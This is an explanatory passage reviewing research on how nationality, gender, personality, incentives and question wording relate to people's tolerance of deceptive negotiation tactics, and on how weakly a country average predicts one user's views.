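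Attitudes also differed by country of residence, though not in a consistent direction. Turks in Germany endorsed lying more, and pretending less, than Turks in Turkey. Greeks in Greece endorsed both deceiving and lying more than Greeks in Cyprus.

These comparisons don't show that moving to another country changes a person's attitudes. People who emigrate differ from those who stay, for example in age, occupation and willingness to take risks, and they may already have viewed lying differently before they left. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to question the same people before and after a move. For an agent, the cause matters less than the fact that two users of the same nationality can come from groups with different average attitudes to lying.

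### Why countries might differ

One explanation for these differences is that people in collectivist cultures see a negotiation as a duty to their own group and will deceive an outsider to fulfil it. *Culture and Deception in Business Negotiations* (Triandis, Carnevale, Gelfand and colleagues, 2001) provides some evidence for this, having found more reported deception in the more collectivist of eight cultures. However, a pattern among cultures may not hold among the individuals within them.

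The label "collectivist" may be too broad to explain much. Stefanidis and colleagues' 2021 survey also measured respondents' personal values. Those who scored high on the vertical, rank-accepting forms of individualism and collectivism endorsed questionable tactics more than those who scored high on the horizontal forms. This suggests that a person's attitude to rank matters at least as much as whether they put the group or the individual first. However, *Attitudes towards questionable negotiation tactics in Turkey*, a survey with 379 complete responses, found that people high on horizontal individualism tended to score high on pretending and deceiving, and lower only on lying.

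Countries that people call "Eastern" also differ in collectivism. *Sino-India difference in collectivism and its association with cultural heritage concerning argumentation* reports that Chinese participants were more collectivist than Indian participants on several measures, and that the Indian participants resembled Americans on some tasks. A finding about Chinese negotiators is therefore weak evidence about Indian negotiators, even if collectivism explains the finding.

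Duty to an in-group is the idea that people owe more honesty to those they have a relationship with than to strangers. Rivers's doctoral thesis, *Ethical decision making in negotiation* (2004), varied how close respondents were to the other party. Chinese negotiators generally rated questionable tactics as more appropriate than Australians did, but their ratings depended more on the social context. Her *Negotiating with the Chinese* (2009) likewise found that Chinese negotiators considered such tactics significantly less appropriate when they had a relationship with the other party.

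The in-group need not be the whole nation, so this can be consistent with the excavator experiment, in which Chinese participants were no gentler with a Chinese buyer. Jia Liu had a Chinese name but was still a stranger. If this explanation is right, a questionnaire that mentions only "your opponent" partly measures how people treat strangers. It will make a country look more tolerant of deception when its people distinguish sharply between strangers and friends. The same Chinese seller might think it acceptable to tell an unknown buyer about an invented rival offer but be ashamed to have an agent tell a former classmate the same thing.

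Elahee and colleagues found that the more businesspeople trusted a counterpart, the less likely they said they were to use certain questionable tactics, and that trust depended on national culture. In *Trust and negotiation tactics*, Elahee and Brooks (2004) found that whether a counterpart was Mexican or foreign predicted both how much Mexican businesspeople trusted the counterpart and which tactics they would use. According to *Culture, Trust, and Negotiation*, North Americans and Western Europeans tend to assume that others deserve trust until they prove otherwise. People who start from that assumption have less reason to deceive in self-defence.

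Trust explains the Mexican results well, but the evidence is correlational. Someone who already plans to deceive a counterpart may justify the plan by deciding that the counterpart isn't trustworthy.

Where courts are slow and contracts hard to enforce, honest negotiators may lose to dishonest ones, and people may come to see deception as normal. *Demographic, cultural, and economic predictors of perceived ethicality of negotiation behavior* (Volkema, 2004) compared nine countries. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, national income per person and Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions (country scores on traits such as individualism) both predicted some of the variation in how appropriate people found one or more of the five categories of tactics, or how likely they were to use them.

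Income is only a rough measure of how good a country's courts are, and rich countries also tend to be individualist. Nine countries are too few to separate the effects of such national characteristics with any confidence. The Taiwanese results are slight evidence against a purely institutional account, because students there were also more tolerant than Canadians, even though Taiwan's political and legal system is very different from the mainland's. The difference between Greeks in Greece and Greeks in Cyprus fits an institutional account better, although the two groups may differ in many other ways.

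People may also differ in what kind of activity they think negotiation is. Rivers and Volkema predicted that Chinese participants would be especially accepting of tactics that resemble those in the *36 Stratagems*, a traditional Chinese collection of ruses for war. They found this for diversion, misrepresentation and false promises. Someone who thinks of bargaining as a contest of wits may consider a well-made diversion skillful.

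Unlike the others, this explanation predicts which tactics will show a gap. Collectivism or low trust should make people more tolerant in general, and neither explains why Canadian and Chinese respondents agreed about high opening demands. Still, anyone who expected greater tolerance of serious deception in China would also have predicted the gaps for misrepresentation and false promises. The gap for diversion supports this explanation more specifically. The results for gifts and paid information suggest a different model, in which bargaining is part of a continuing exchange of favours and has little to do with war.

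These explanations can all be true. Weak courts give people a reason to deal with friends, dealing with friends makes them distinguish more sharply between friends and strangers, and children grow up hearing stories about how to handle strangers. Surveys taken at a single time can't show which came first.

### Honest conduct outside negotiations

In *Intrinsic honesty and the prevalence of rule violations across societies*, Gächter and Schulz (2016) had 2,568 young people in 23 countries roll a die in private and report the number. Higher numbers earned more money, except that a six earned nothing. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, but the researchers could compare each group's reports with what fair dice would produce. Groups from countries with more corruption, tax evasion and political fraud claimed more money on average. The country data came from 2003, when the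 participants were too young to have contributed to the fraud themselves, so it is more likely that the society influenced its young people than the reverse.

This gives the institutional explanation better support than the attitude surveys do. Even where rule-breaking was common, most people did not claim the maximum. Many seem to have been dishonest only as far as they could justify to themselves, for example by rolling again and reporting the better result.

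Cohn and colleagues (2019), in *Civic Honesty Around the Globe*, handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels, post offices and other institutions in 40 countries, and recorded whether staff emailed the owner. The share who did varied widely between countries, but in 38 of the 40, staff were more likely to email when the wallet contained money.

China ranked near the bottom, but this may not support the negotiation surveys, because the original study counted people as honest only if they sent an email about the wallet. Qian Yang and colleagues (2023) repeated the study in China in *Unraveling controversies over civic honesty measurement* and also checked what had happened to the wallets. Few people sent an email, as before, but many more had kept the wallet safe for its owner to collect.

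Neither the die-roll experiment nor the lost-wallet experiment involved bargaining. A false die report takes a little money from a research budget, and the owner of a lost wallet isn't competing with the finder. A negotiator's counterpart wants a better price and may be bluffing too. Many people who would return a stranger's wallet would also falsely tell that stranger that another buyer had called. The experiments make it more believable that countries differ in how honestly people behave as well as in how they answer questionnaires, but they can't show how much an average Canadian or Chinese seller would lie about a car.

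### Whether the ratings are comparable

A gap between two countries' ratings is a gap in tolerance only if the questionnaire works alike in both. Several things can go wrong.

The first problem is that the people surveyed may not be typical of their countries. Xiao and Ma surveyed business students, and most of the working people in Liu and colleagues' study were young and attending university courses. How such groups differ from their compatriots may vary by country, because people who study business in a rich country come from different parts of society than those who study it in a fast-growing one. *Moral decision making in international sales negotiations* examined what 332 experienced negotiators in Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Russia and Greece considered morally acceptable. Such samples avoid the problem of inexperience, but people who sell for a living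 are no more typical than students of users selling one car.

Translation is another source of error. Bilingual colleagues translated Liu and colleagues' questionnaire into Chinese, and it was then translated back into English as a check. This procedure catches changes of meaning better than changes of tone, and tone matters in items with phrases such as "expensive gifts" or "personal favors". If a phrase sounds like bribery in one language and good manners in another, it can pass the check and still shift the ratings.

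People in different countries also use rating scales differently. Some groups tend to agree with whatever they read, and some avoid the ends of the scale. A general habit of giving higher numbers can't explain the difference between Canada and China, because it would have raised the ratings for traditional bargaining too. A preference for the middle of the scale is a more plausible explanation. Canadians rated the harsher tactics far below the midpoint and traditional bargaining close to it, so a group that held the same opinions but preferred the middle would differ from them on roughly the same tactics as the Chinese group did.

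The published figures make it unlikely that a tendency to answer near the midpoint is the main explanation. To account for the averages, Chinese respondents would have had to place their answers about 40 percent closer to the midpoint. If they all had, their standard deviations would also have shrunk by about 40 percent, but the largest reduction in the table is 13 percent. This tendency also can't change the order of two tactics on the same side of the midpoint, yet information gathering overtook traditional bargaining in China.

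The hardest problem is whether the factors mean the same thing in each country. The factor model described earlier treats a rating as a baseline plus a loading multiplied by the person's attitude. If the loadings are the same in two countries, the gap between their average ratings of a tactic is:

gap in ratings = gap in baselines + loading × gap in attitudes

Researchers want to compare attitudes between countries, but a harsher translation, or a local custom that makes one tactic seem normal, shifts the baseline and creates a gap in ratings even if attitudes are identical. If the loadings (how strongly ratings change with attitudes) also differ, a one-point difference in ratings doesn't correspond to the same difference in attitude in both countries.

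Rivers tested the factor loadings in her 2004 thesis by comparing Chinese and Australian answers to the SINS scale. She concluded that deriving types of tactics from people's ratings is flawed because the pattern of ratings probably varies between groups of negotiators, and she proposed defining the types by concept beforehand. Other research also casts doubt on the five factors, as it found three classes of tactics (pretending, deceiving and lying) in Turkey, Peru and Austria. Researchers may therefore describe the same country differently depending on whether they start from five factors or three.

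Liu and colleagues' figures show that the same factor can mean quite different things in different countries. In Canada, people's views on information gathering were most closely related to their views on misrepresentation (a correlation of 0.68) and least closely to their views on traditional bargaining (0.48). In China, they were most closely related to views on traditional bargaining (0.63) and least closely to views on attacking the opponent's network (0.42). Canadians seem to have grouped paid information and gifts with misrepresentation, and Chinese respondents with traditional bargaining. If a Canadian and a Chinese respondent both rate such a tactic 4, the Canadian is more likely to be lenient about lies.

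## Differences between people, and in one person across situations

Views on deceptive tactics vary more among people from the same country than between countries. In the comparison of Canada and China, every gap between the two averages was smaller than the standard deviation within either country. Part of this variation is related to lasting differences between people, such as gender, personality and occupation. A person's willingness to deceive can also change with the stakes, the buyer's questions or even the wording of the problem.

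### How much a trait explains

*Moral identity* is the importance someone attaches to being a caring, fair and honest person. Kennedy, Kray and Ku (2017), in *A social-cognitive approach to understanding gender differences in negotiator ethics*, measured it in 324 American undergraduates, along with *moral disengagement*, which means excusing conduct that breaks one's own standards, for instance by blaming the victim. The students also filled in the 16-item SINS scale. Gaspar and Schweitzer, who studied confidence, asked people how well they expected to do in a negotiation and how likely they were to use eight deceptive tactics. Jahan and Mell (2024), in *Unraveling the Tapestry of Deception and Personality*, had 258 Americans bargain with a software opponent, complete a personality questionnaire and rate whether deception had been necessary for success.

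The last column of the table shows the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in people's answers associated with the characteristic.

| Characteristic | Related to | Study | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | Endorsement of SINS tactics | Kennedy and colleagues | −0.30 | 9% |
| Moral identity | Endorsement of SINS tactics | Kennedy and colleagues | −0.24 | 6% |
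| Moral disengagement | Endorsement of SINS tactics | Kennedy and colleagues | 0.51 | 26% |
| Confidence (119 people online) | Intention to deceive | Gaspar and Schweitzer | 0.37 | 14% |
| Confidence (65 business professionals) | Intention to deceive | Gaspar and Schweitzer | 0.42 | 18% |
| Neuroticism | Belief that deception was necessary | Jahan and Mell | 0.51 | 26% |
| Openness | Belief that deception was necessary | Jahan and Mell | 0.46 | 21% |
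| Extraversion | Belief that deception was necessary | Jahan and Mell | −0.43 | 19% |

These characteristics leave most of the variation unexplained, even when combined. Gender and moral identity together account for about 13 percent of the variation in the students' SINS scores. Guessing the overall average for every student would typically give an error of about one point on the seven-point scale. Taking each student's gender and moral identity into account would reduce that error to about 0.94 points.

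The figure for moral disengagement is less useful than it looks, because the questionnaire overlaps with what it is being correlated with. One item, "It's ok to omit information if the buyer doesn't ask the right questions", is itself an opinion about a deceptive tactic, so the correlation is partly between two measures of people's views on deception.

The personality results need care for a different reason, which is that someone can believe lying was necessary to win and still refuse to do it. Participants who had lied may also have decided afterwards that they had no choice. People who scored higher on openness, conscientiousness or agreeableness believed more strongly that deception was necessary, but also rated themselves as more truthful. Jahan and Mell suggest that such people are morally torn. Some participants may also simply agree with most statements they read, although this doesn't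 explain why extraverts gave lower ratings on both. The self-reports had some value, because among 64 participants whose lies the software recorded, those who had lied rated themselves as less truthful.

Confident people seem to deceive more because they expect to get away with it. Among the 65 professionals, the intention to deceive correlated more strongly with the perceived risk of detection (−0.59) than with confidence. Someone who scores low may therefore only doubt their skill at lying, like the shy seller who could not pretend to be indifferent.

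Competitiveness may also help explain why some people are more willing to lie than others. Kennedy and Kray (2022), in *Gender Similarities and Differences in Dishonesty*, report that men are often more competitive than women and that this helps to account for men's greater willingness to lie in negotiations. Competitiveness is also partly a mood. The Program on Negotiation's *Deceptive Tactics in Negotiation* describes two experiments by Pierce and Thompson in which feeling competitive towards a counterpart led women to lie more and feeling empathy led men to lie less, with either feeling removing the difference between the sexes.

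The evidence on occupation is thinner. According to Kennedy and Kray, male and female lawyers lie to similar degrees, as do male and female politicians, perhaps because people in those professions see deception as a sign of competence. *Gender and Attorney Negotiation Ethics* (2012) cites studies of accounting students, health practitioners and business students in which women were less tolerant of unethical conduct, but describes the wider evidence as mixed. Business students may also be unrepresentative, since earlier research suggested that they have lower ethical standards than their peers. It's hard to know whether an occupation changes people's standards or attracts people whose standards already fit it.

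### Principled and corrupt negotiators

Some researchers look for types of people instead of single traits. *The ethical profile of global marketing negotiators* (2014) used answers from 995 marketing executives in six countries. The questionnaires covered four characteristics:

- Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends;
- opportunism, the pursuit of one's own interest by dishonest means if they are available;
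- relativism, the belief that there are no moral rules valid for everyone;
- idealism, the belief that one can and should avoid harming others.

Researchers used cluster analysis, which groups people with similar answers, and found two types of negotiator, "corrupt" and "principled". The "corrupt" negotiators were more Machiavellian, relativist and opportunistic, and less idealistic. They also viewed unethical negotiation tactics more favourably.

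Both labels are stronger than the method justifies. Cluster analysis can divide a population even when most of its members fall in the middle, and two executives just on either side of the dividing line may resemble each other more than they resemble the typical member of their own type. The link with tactics isn't surprising, since someone who admits to manipulating people will probably also approve of misleading them in a negotiation.

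The method groups individuals by their answers, so executives from one country can belong to different types. But finding two types doesn't show how closely type is related to nationality. The two would be unrelated if half the executives in every country were principled, but closely related if the share were nine in ten in one country and one in ten in another.

Tolerance for deception varies even among people who share a country. Goelzner and colleagues surveyed 304 people in Austria and found that idealists tended to reject pretending, deceiving and lying alike. Trust in other people had a narrower effect, with trusting respondents less inclined to endorse pretending.

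### Is the gender gap a matter of character?

On the SINS scale, the male undergraduates averaged 3.31 and the women 2.71. This gap of 0.63 standard deviations is larger than four of the five gaps between Canada and China. Even so, in a randomly chosen pair of one man and one woman from this group, the woman would be more tolerant about one time in three.

Kennedy and colleagues found a smaller gap in a case very similar to the car sale. They asked 217 adults to imagine using Craigslist to sell a used car with no fuel cap and a transmission that sometimes failed. Men expected to negotiate more opportunistically than women did, averaging 3.40 against 2.93 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.37 standard deviations.

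The gap between men and women is even smaller in what they do. Kennedy and Kray cite a combined analysis of 8,728 observations in which 64 percent of men and 56 percent of women told lies that benefited them at someone else's expense. Gender accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in who lied. In one set of email negotiations, though, 25 percent of men and 11 percent of women used deception to get a deal that harmed their counterpart.

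Kennedy and colleagues explain the gap by character. Across 33 samples with 19,797 people, women had stronger moral identities than men, with a correlation of 0.21. The researchers argue that people with a strong moral identity make fewer excuses for deception and therefore endorse it less. The data from the 324 students fit this account, but the path explains little. Its strength is the product of its three links (gender to moral identity, moral identity to excuses, and excuses to endorsement):

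0.16 × 0.24 × 0.45 ≈ 0.017

The total effect of gender on the same scale is 0.30, so this path accounts for about 6 percent of the gender gap. Two thirds of the gap remained after the researchers took both moral identity and moral disengagement into account.

Laura Kray and Michael Haselhuhn had earlier studied the effect of circumstances. Pacific Standard's *Men’s Morals Are Malleable* describes their 2012 study, in which 115 business students read about someone who wanted to buy a house and tear it down. The elderly owners loved the house and assumed the buyer would maintain it. Men were more comfortable than women with the buyer keeping quiet about the plan, and men who saw negotiation as a test of masculinity had lower standards. In another experiment, men found it easier to justify inventing a rival offer when they did it themselves than when someone else did. Women did not make this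 distinction. *Male Pragmatism in Ethical Decision Making* similarly reports that men's judgements of a dilemma depended on which party they identified with, while women's did not.

This evidence suggests that men's standards change with the situation and women's do not. Kennedy and colleagues found the opposite when they reanalysed an experiment that varied the money at stake. In it, 112 business students played managers hiring someone who insisted on at least two years in the job. The managers knew that the job would end in six months. They could win $50 or $150, and in some groups the prize went to whoever agreed the lowest salary. Raters watched videotapes of the negotiations and classified what each manager said about job security.

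| Manager's response | Women, $50 | Women, $150 | Men, $50 | Men, $150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the truth | 23% | 22% | 17% | 32% |
| Refused to answer | 50% | 33% | 29% | 27% |
| Concealed the truth | 20% | 17% | 21% | 18% |
| Lied | 7% | 28% | 33% | 23% |

The groups were small. Two of 30 women (7 percent) lied for $50, and ten of 36 (28 percent) lied for $150. The larger prize hardly changed the share of women who told the truth. The additional lies replaced refusals and, to a lesser extent, vaguer forms of concealment, so the money seems to have influenced mainly women who would otherwise have withheld the information. The change among men was not statistically significant.

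Kennedy and colleagues think that the prospect of money temporarily pushes moral identity out of mind, and that this affects people with a strong moral identity more. Their follow-up with 194 undergraduates supports only part of this. Women's intention to lie rose when the prize depended on a low salary, while men's did not, but moral identity was just as strong with that incentive as without it. The researchers point out that they measured how important morality was to people, not whether they were thinking about it at the time. A simpler possibility is that many of the men who were willing to lie were already doing so for $50.

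The two lines of research, both of which involved Kray, are compatible because they varied different things. One varied whose side a person was on, which affected men's judgements, and the other varied how much the person stood to win, which affected women's conduct. Neither sex, then, has standards that stay the same in all conditions. In their review, Kennedy and Kray call the gender gap small and changeable, and cite an experiment in which men and women lied equally until the researchers threatened the men's sense of masculinity, after which the men lied more.

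The review also cites a finding that women deceived as much as men when they negotiated for someone else, but less than men when they negotiated for themselves. How honestly someone bargains over their own car may therefore be a poor guide to how honestly they would bargain over a friend's.

Other researchers emphasise rivalry between men. *Male immorality* argues that men negotiate less ethically mainly in situations related to competing for mates, and reports that desire for a partner was associated with unethical negotiating among male employees but not female ones. Circumstances may matter less when both negotiators are men. In *Sweet Little Lies*, Olekalns, Kulik and Chew found that trust and the other negotiator's strategy made relatively little difference to deception in all-male pairs.

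### Temptation and suspicion

Tenbrunsel (1998), in *Misrepresentation and expectations of misrepresentation in an ethical dilemma*, found that negotiators with more to gain from lying misrepresented more and expected more misrepresentation from their opponents. Their own incentives were no evidence about their opponents' honesty, so they seem to have expected dishonesty because doing so made their own lies easier to justify.

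Tenbrunsel also tested self-defence, a more respectable reason for lying. When opponents had more to gain, negotiators expected more lies from them but did not lie more themselves. Negotiators who expected more lies did tell more, but this was only a correlation, and overall the study gave modest support to the idea of defensive lying. So when a car seller says that buyers all lie anyway, this may be an honest forecast or an excuse. An agent that reads it as permission to lie to a dishonest buyer would be assuming it is an honest forecast.

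Temptation affects some people more than others. *Moral Identity and the Self Regulation of Unethical Workplace Behavior* (2012) starts from the view that neither personality nor situation alone can explain conduct, and examines whether rewards for misconduct and a feeling of unfair treatment weaken the influence of moral identity. If they do, an agent could use a user's strong moral identity to help predict how much deception the user would accept in an ordinary sale, but the prediction would be less reliable if the user felt cheated.

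### Flattery and framing

Gaspar and Schweitzer used a fake test result to change students' confidence, which can look like a stable trait. They told some students that they had scored in the 97th percentile on a test of negotiating aptitude, and others in the 47th. The students then sold a used iPod by online chat to a computer program, which they believed was another participant, and earned 5 percent of the price. Each student knew that the iPod had frozen twice, and the buyer wrote, "The iPod doesn't have any problems, does it?"

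The 201 students in the analysis all had the same iPod, question and commission, and their situations differed only in what they had just heard about their own ability. Fifty percent of those with the flattering score hid the fault, compared with 35 percent of the others.

Wording can have a similar effect. Kern and Chugh (2009), in *Bounded Ethicality*, found that people behaved less ethically when a decision was described as a possible loss than as a possible gain. In one of their three experiments, negotiators lied more under the loss description. In another, the difference appeared only under time pressure. For the user selling the car, "You might lose $800 on this" and "You might make another $800" could describe the same offer, but a hurried user might answer a question about lying differently after each.

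### What the buyer asks

A seller can stay silent about a car's past collision only until a buyer asks about it. Schweitzer and Croson (1999), in *Curtailing Deception*, examined the effect of direct questions in two studies. In the first, with 80 participants, direct questions reduced deception. In the second, with 74 negotiating pairs, they were particularly effective against lies of omission but may have increased outright lies.

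The seller's position explains both results. Before the buyer asks, the seller has nothing to lose by staying silent and makes no false statement. Once asked, the seller has to tell the truth, visibly refuse, give a misleading answer or lie. Some people who were content to say nothing will then tell the truth, and others will lie. Someone's tolerance for withholding therefore does not reliably predict what they will do when a buyer asks directly.

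The form of the question matters too. Minson, VanEpps and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth*, compared three forms, which a car buyer might use as follows:

- a general question, such as "How is the car?";
- a positive assumption question, such as "It hasn't been in an accident, has it?";
- a negative assumption question, such as "What accidents has it been in?".

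People revealed more unfavourable information when a question assumed a problem than when it took either of the other two forms. This held both when they answered questions about their own undesirable conduct at work and in face-to-face recruitment meetings. The researchers attributed the effect to what people inferred about the person asking. A buyer who asks which accidents the car has been in sounds well informed and likely to persist, so a lie seems riskier. Such questions also have a drawback for the buyer, because people thought worse of someone who asked assertively about uncommon behaviour.

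The iPod buyer's question assumed that there was no problem. Some sellers who hid the fault might have admitted it if the buyer had instead asked, "What problems has it had?" If so, whether they lied depended partly on how the buyer phrased the question.

### Three ways to understand a personal limit

Owen, the hypothetical respondent who was fairly tolerant of misrepresentation, might rate making up an $8,800 offer 5 out of 7. If people's behavior changes with a prize, a compliment or a buyer's phrasing, it's unclear what we can learn about him from this rating.

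He may have a *fixed threshold*, a line between tactics he accepts and tactics he rejects that stays the same regardless of the buyer or the amount of money involved. Since he minds inflated prices more than lies, he would need a separate line for each kind of tactic. Some evidence is compatible with fixed thresholds. In the hiring experiment, about three quarters of the managers did not lie even when they could win $150, although many of them refused to answer or concealed the truth.

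A person can also violate their own standard without changing it. Someone who lies for $150 and is ashamed afterwards may still consider such lies unacceptable. Kennedy and Kray cite their own research with Van Zant, in which negotiators who deceived were less satisfied with their deals, even when the lie went undetected and made them money.

Alternatively, Owen may follow a *rule with conditions*. He might tell a dealer about an invented offer but not a private buyer, or keep quiet about repaired damage unless somebody asks. His answers would then vary by case even though his rule stayed the same. The Chinese negotiators who were stricter with people they knew may have followed such a rule. A questionnaire that leaves out the condition would not detect it.

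Some influences on people's behavior could not be part of their own rules about when deception is acceptable. Owen could defend being less scrupulous with a buyer who has lied to him, and he might say that he would lie only if he badly needed the money. He would hardly say that he may hide a fault after receiving a flattering test score, or that a false claim becomes acceptable when someone describes the price as a loss. If either of these influenced him, he would probably consider it a mistake.

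The remaining possibility is that he had no settled view and gave *an attitude made up on the spot*. When asked about an invented offer, he would have thought of whatever came to mind, perhaps a rude buyer he once dealt with, and arrived at 5. The answer would be sincere, but different wording or a better mood could have produced a 3. The iPod and framing experiments are the best evidence for this explanation, because the facts of the deal stayed the same. The effect of time pressure complicates it. People who had time to think were not swayed by the wording, and they may have had steadier views.

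These experiments can't show which description fits a particular person, because the researchers compared groups and did not observe the same seller with and without the flattering score. A difference of 15 percentage points implies that at least 15 in every 100 sellers would have acted differently in the other group, but the other 85 could all have acted the same in either group. One person may also be firm about some tactics and undecided about others. Owen could have rejected false promises all his life but never considered whether an agent should wait six hours before answering a good offer.

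Most surveys of negotiators ask each person once, but to tell the three apart, a researcher would have to ask the same person about the same tactic several times, changing the buyer, the stakes and the wording. Answers that never changed would suggest a fixed threshold. If they changed only in ways the person had described beforehand, a rule with conditions would be more likely. If they changed with the wording alone, the person was probably making up an answer each time.

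## What a country average says about one person

An agent can rarely ask its user the same question several times, but it often knows which country the user comes from. Average tolerance for deception differs between countries, so nationality is some evidence of what a person would accept. The strength of that evidence depends on how much people within each country differ.

### How far two countries overlap

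The excavator experiment described by Cambridge Judge Business School is a good test case because it found an unusually large gap. Americans facing an American buyer averaged 2.75 on the seven-point scale, and Chinese participants facing a Chinese buyer averaged 4.06. The calculation also needs a standard deviation, assumed here to be 1.2 points in both countries. It was about 1 point among the American undergraduates Kennedy and colleagues surveyed, who also rated 16 tactics, but the assumed figure is higher because working adults probably vary more.

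The gap in standard deviations, usually written *d*, is then:

d = (4.06 − 2.75) / 1.2 ≈ 1.09

Assume also that the scores in each country follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The two curves share this much of their area:

overlap = 2Φ(−d/2) = 2Φ(−0.546) ≈ 0.585

Here Φ(x) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations from its average. The two curves cross at a score of about 3.4, halfway between the averages and d/2 standard deviations from each. About 29 percent of the Chinese participants would score below that point, and about 29 percent of the Americans would score above it. Together these shares make up the overlap of about 59 percent. If one American and one Chinese participant were chosen at random, the American would be the more tolerant about 22 percent of the time.

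A second formula gives the share of all the variation in scores that nationality accounts for, if the two groups are equally large:

share = d² / (d² + 4) ≈ 0.23

The 4 in the formula arises because each country's average lies d/2 from the joint average, which makes the variance between countries d²/4. The variance within each country is 1 because d is measured in standard deviations. Dividing d²/4 by the total variance, d²/4 + 1, gives the formula.

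The other 77 percent of the variation is between people of the same nationality. Someone who guessed the joint average of 3.4 for every participant would typically be wrong by about 1.37 points. Guessing each person's country average instead would reduce the error by about 12 percent, to 1.2 points. That is twice the improvement from gender and moral identity combined among the American students, so nationality is not a negligible cue in this comparison.

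### What nationality adds to a guess

A probability is more useful to an agent than a share of variance. For example, it might want to know how likely a person is to score 5 or more, well above the midpoint of 4. Under the same assumptions, about 3 percent of Americans and 22 percent of Chinese participants would score that high.

Bayes' rule describes how a new piece of information should change a probability:

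P(T | C) = P(C | T) × P(T) / P(C)

Half of the 2,000 people in the pool are Chinese and half are American. Of the 247 people who score 5 or more, 217 are Chinese and 30 are American. Learning that someone is Chinese therefore raises the probability that they score 5 or more from about 12 percent to about 22 percent, and learning that they are American lowers it to 3 percent.

Chinese people make up 88 percent of the highly tolerant group in this pool, but only 22 percent of them are highly tolerant. Someone who infers from the first figure that a Chinese user is highly tolerant will be wrong about most Chinese users.

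These scores are averages over 16 tactics, but the agent selling the car has to decide about one, such as inventing an $8,800 offer. People's ratings of a single tactic vary more than their averages do. In the class that Volkema and colleagues surveyed, the standard deviations for single tactics ranged from 1.37 to 2.15. The last row of the table is for a single tactic, assuming a standard deviation of 1.8 and the same country averages as before. Single ratings are whole numbers, so that row counts anything above 4.5 as a 5 or more.

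| What is rated | Assumed standard deviation | Gap (d) | Overlap | Share of variance | Americans at 5 or more | Chinese at 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 tactics | 1.0 | 1.31 | 51% | 30% | 1% | 17% |
| Average of 16 tactics | 1.2 | 1.09 | 59% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| One tactic | 1.8 | 0.73 | 72% | 12% | 17% | 40% |

For a single tactic, knowing a user's nationality changes the probability from about 28 percent to 40 percent if the user is Chinese and to 17 percent if the user is American. In every row, a Chinese participant is more likely to score below 5 than to score 5 or higher.

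The bell curve is only an approximation, because with an average of 2.75 and a standard deviation of 1.2, it puts about 7 percent of Americans below 1, the lowest possible score. The real distribution must be lopsided, probably with a longer tail towards high scores, so the share of very tolerant Americans may well be more than 3 percent. That would make nationality a slightly weaker cue.

### When groups and individuals point in opposite directions

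So far the agent has used only the average of the user's own country. It might also try to use a reason for the average. Suppose it has learned that collectivist countries report more deception, and notices that its user is devoted to family and colleagues. It might conclude that this user in particular would tolerate lies. That inference is an example of the *ecological fallacy*, which means inferring something about a person from a relation that holds only between groups. ("Ecological" is an old term for data about whole populations or areas.)

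*Culture and Deception in Business Negotiations* shows that inferring a person's behaviour from a cultural average can fail badly. The study measured the propensity to lie and to bribe among 1,583 participants from eight cultures, who responded to a simulated international negotiation. The more collectivist cultures reported more deception, but individuals who scored high on *allocentrism*, a personality trait consisting of behaviours typical of collectivist cultures, reported less. The agent's inference about its devoted user would therefore have been in the wrong direction.

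An invented example with nine people shows how the two findings can both be true, though they sound contradictory. Each cell gives a person's group loyalty, then their willingness to deceive, both on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Country | Least loyal person | Middle person | Most loyal person | Country average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |
| B | 2, 6 | 4, 4 | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |
| C | 3, 7 | 5, 5 | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

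Average loyalty and deception rise together from country to country in the last column, but deception falls as loyalty rises within each row. The correlation is +1 among the three country averages and −0.6 among the nine people. The most loyal person in country C has a deception score of only 3, even though C has the highest average deception score.

Such a pattern could arise if something in country C, such as slow courts, raised everyone's scores, while loyalty made individuals more careful about breaking rules. It is unknown whether this explains the results for the eight cultures. The more collectivist cultures also reported stronger guilt, shame and disgust after deceiving, so people there can't simply have been more comfortable with it. An agent would therefore also be wrong to take a high rate of reported deception as a sign of approval.

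The problem is much older than research on negotiation. McSweeney (2013), in *Fashion founded on a flaw*, describes how the sociologist W. S. Robinson demonstrated it in 1950 with data on illiteracy and foreign birth in the United States. Immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate (a correlation of 0.12 among individuals), but states with more immigrants had less illiteracy (a correlation of −0.53 among states), because immigrants had tended to settle where the native-born population was more literate.

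A group can have a characteristic that none of its members has. McSweeney gives the example of a hung jury, which is indecisive because its members have made up their minds and disagree.

### How much values vary within a country

The calculation for Americans and Chinese used two countries that differ widely. Nationality usually explains less of the variation when many countries are compared. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) combined 558 studies, covering 32 countries and regions, of the values in Hofstede's framework, such as individualism and the acceptance of unequal power. Between 16 and 21 percent of the variation in these values was between countries, and the rest was within them.

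Even those figures probably overstate what nationality reveals about a person, because each data point was the average of a sample, and averaging removes most of the differences between the people in it. In studies of individual answers, country explained much less of the variation. Taras and colleagues cite a reanalysis of Hofstede's data that put the share at 1 to 7 percent, and Hofstede reported 4.2 percent. For individualism, McSweeney cites a review that put it at 1.2 percent. Answers to single survey questions contain a good deal of random error, which lowers these percentages, so the true share for a well-measured attitude may lie between them and the earlier figures.

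Taras and colleagues also tested other ways of grouping people, including by occupation. Sorting samples into seven occupational groups accounted for about half of the variation in attitudes to unequal power, more than sorting them into 32 countries. Country accounted for more of the variation in values related to competition and success (18.5 percent, against 12.8 percent for occupation), although it had the advantage of many more categories. The researchers suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may share more work-related values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away.

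In Quartz's *Why you shouldn’t identify your colleagues with their home country*, Taras goes further and says he could predict a person's cultural values fairly accurately from their income, but would probably get them wrong from their nationality. This claim is too strong because the data are sample averages, which can't show how well income predicts one person's values. An agent that guessed a user's honesty from their salary instead of their nationality would also still be relying on a group average.

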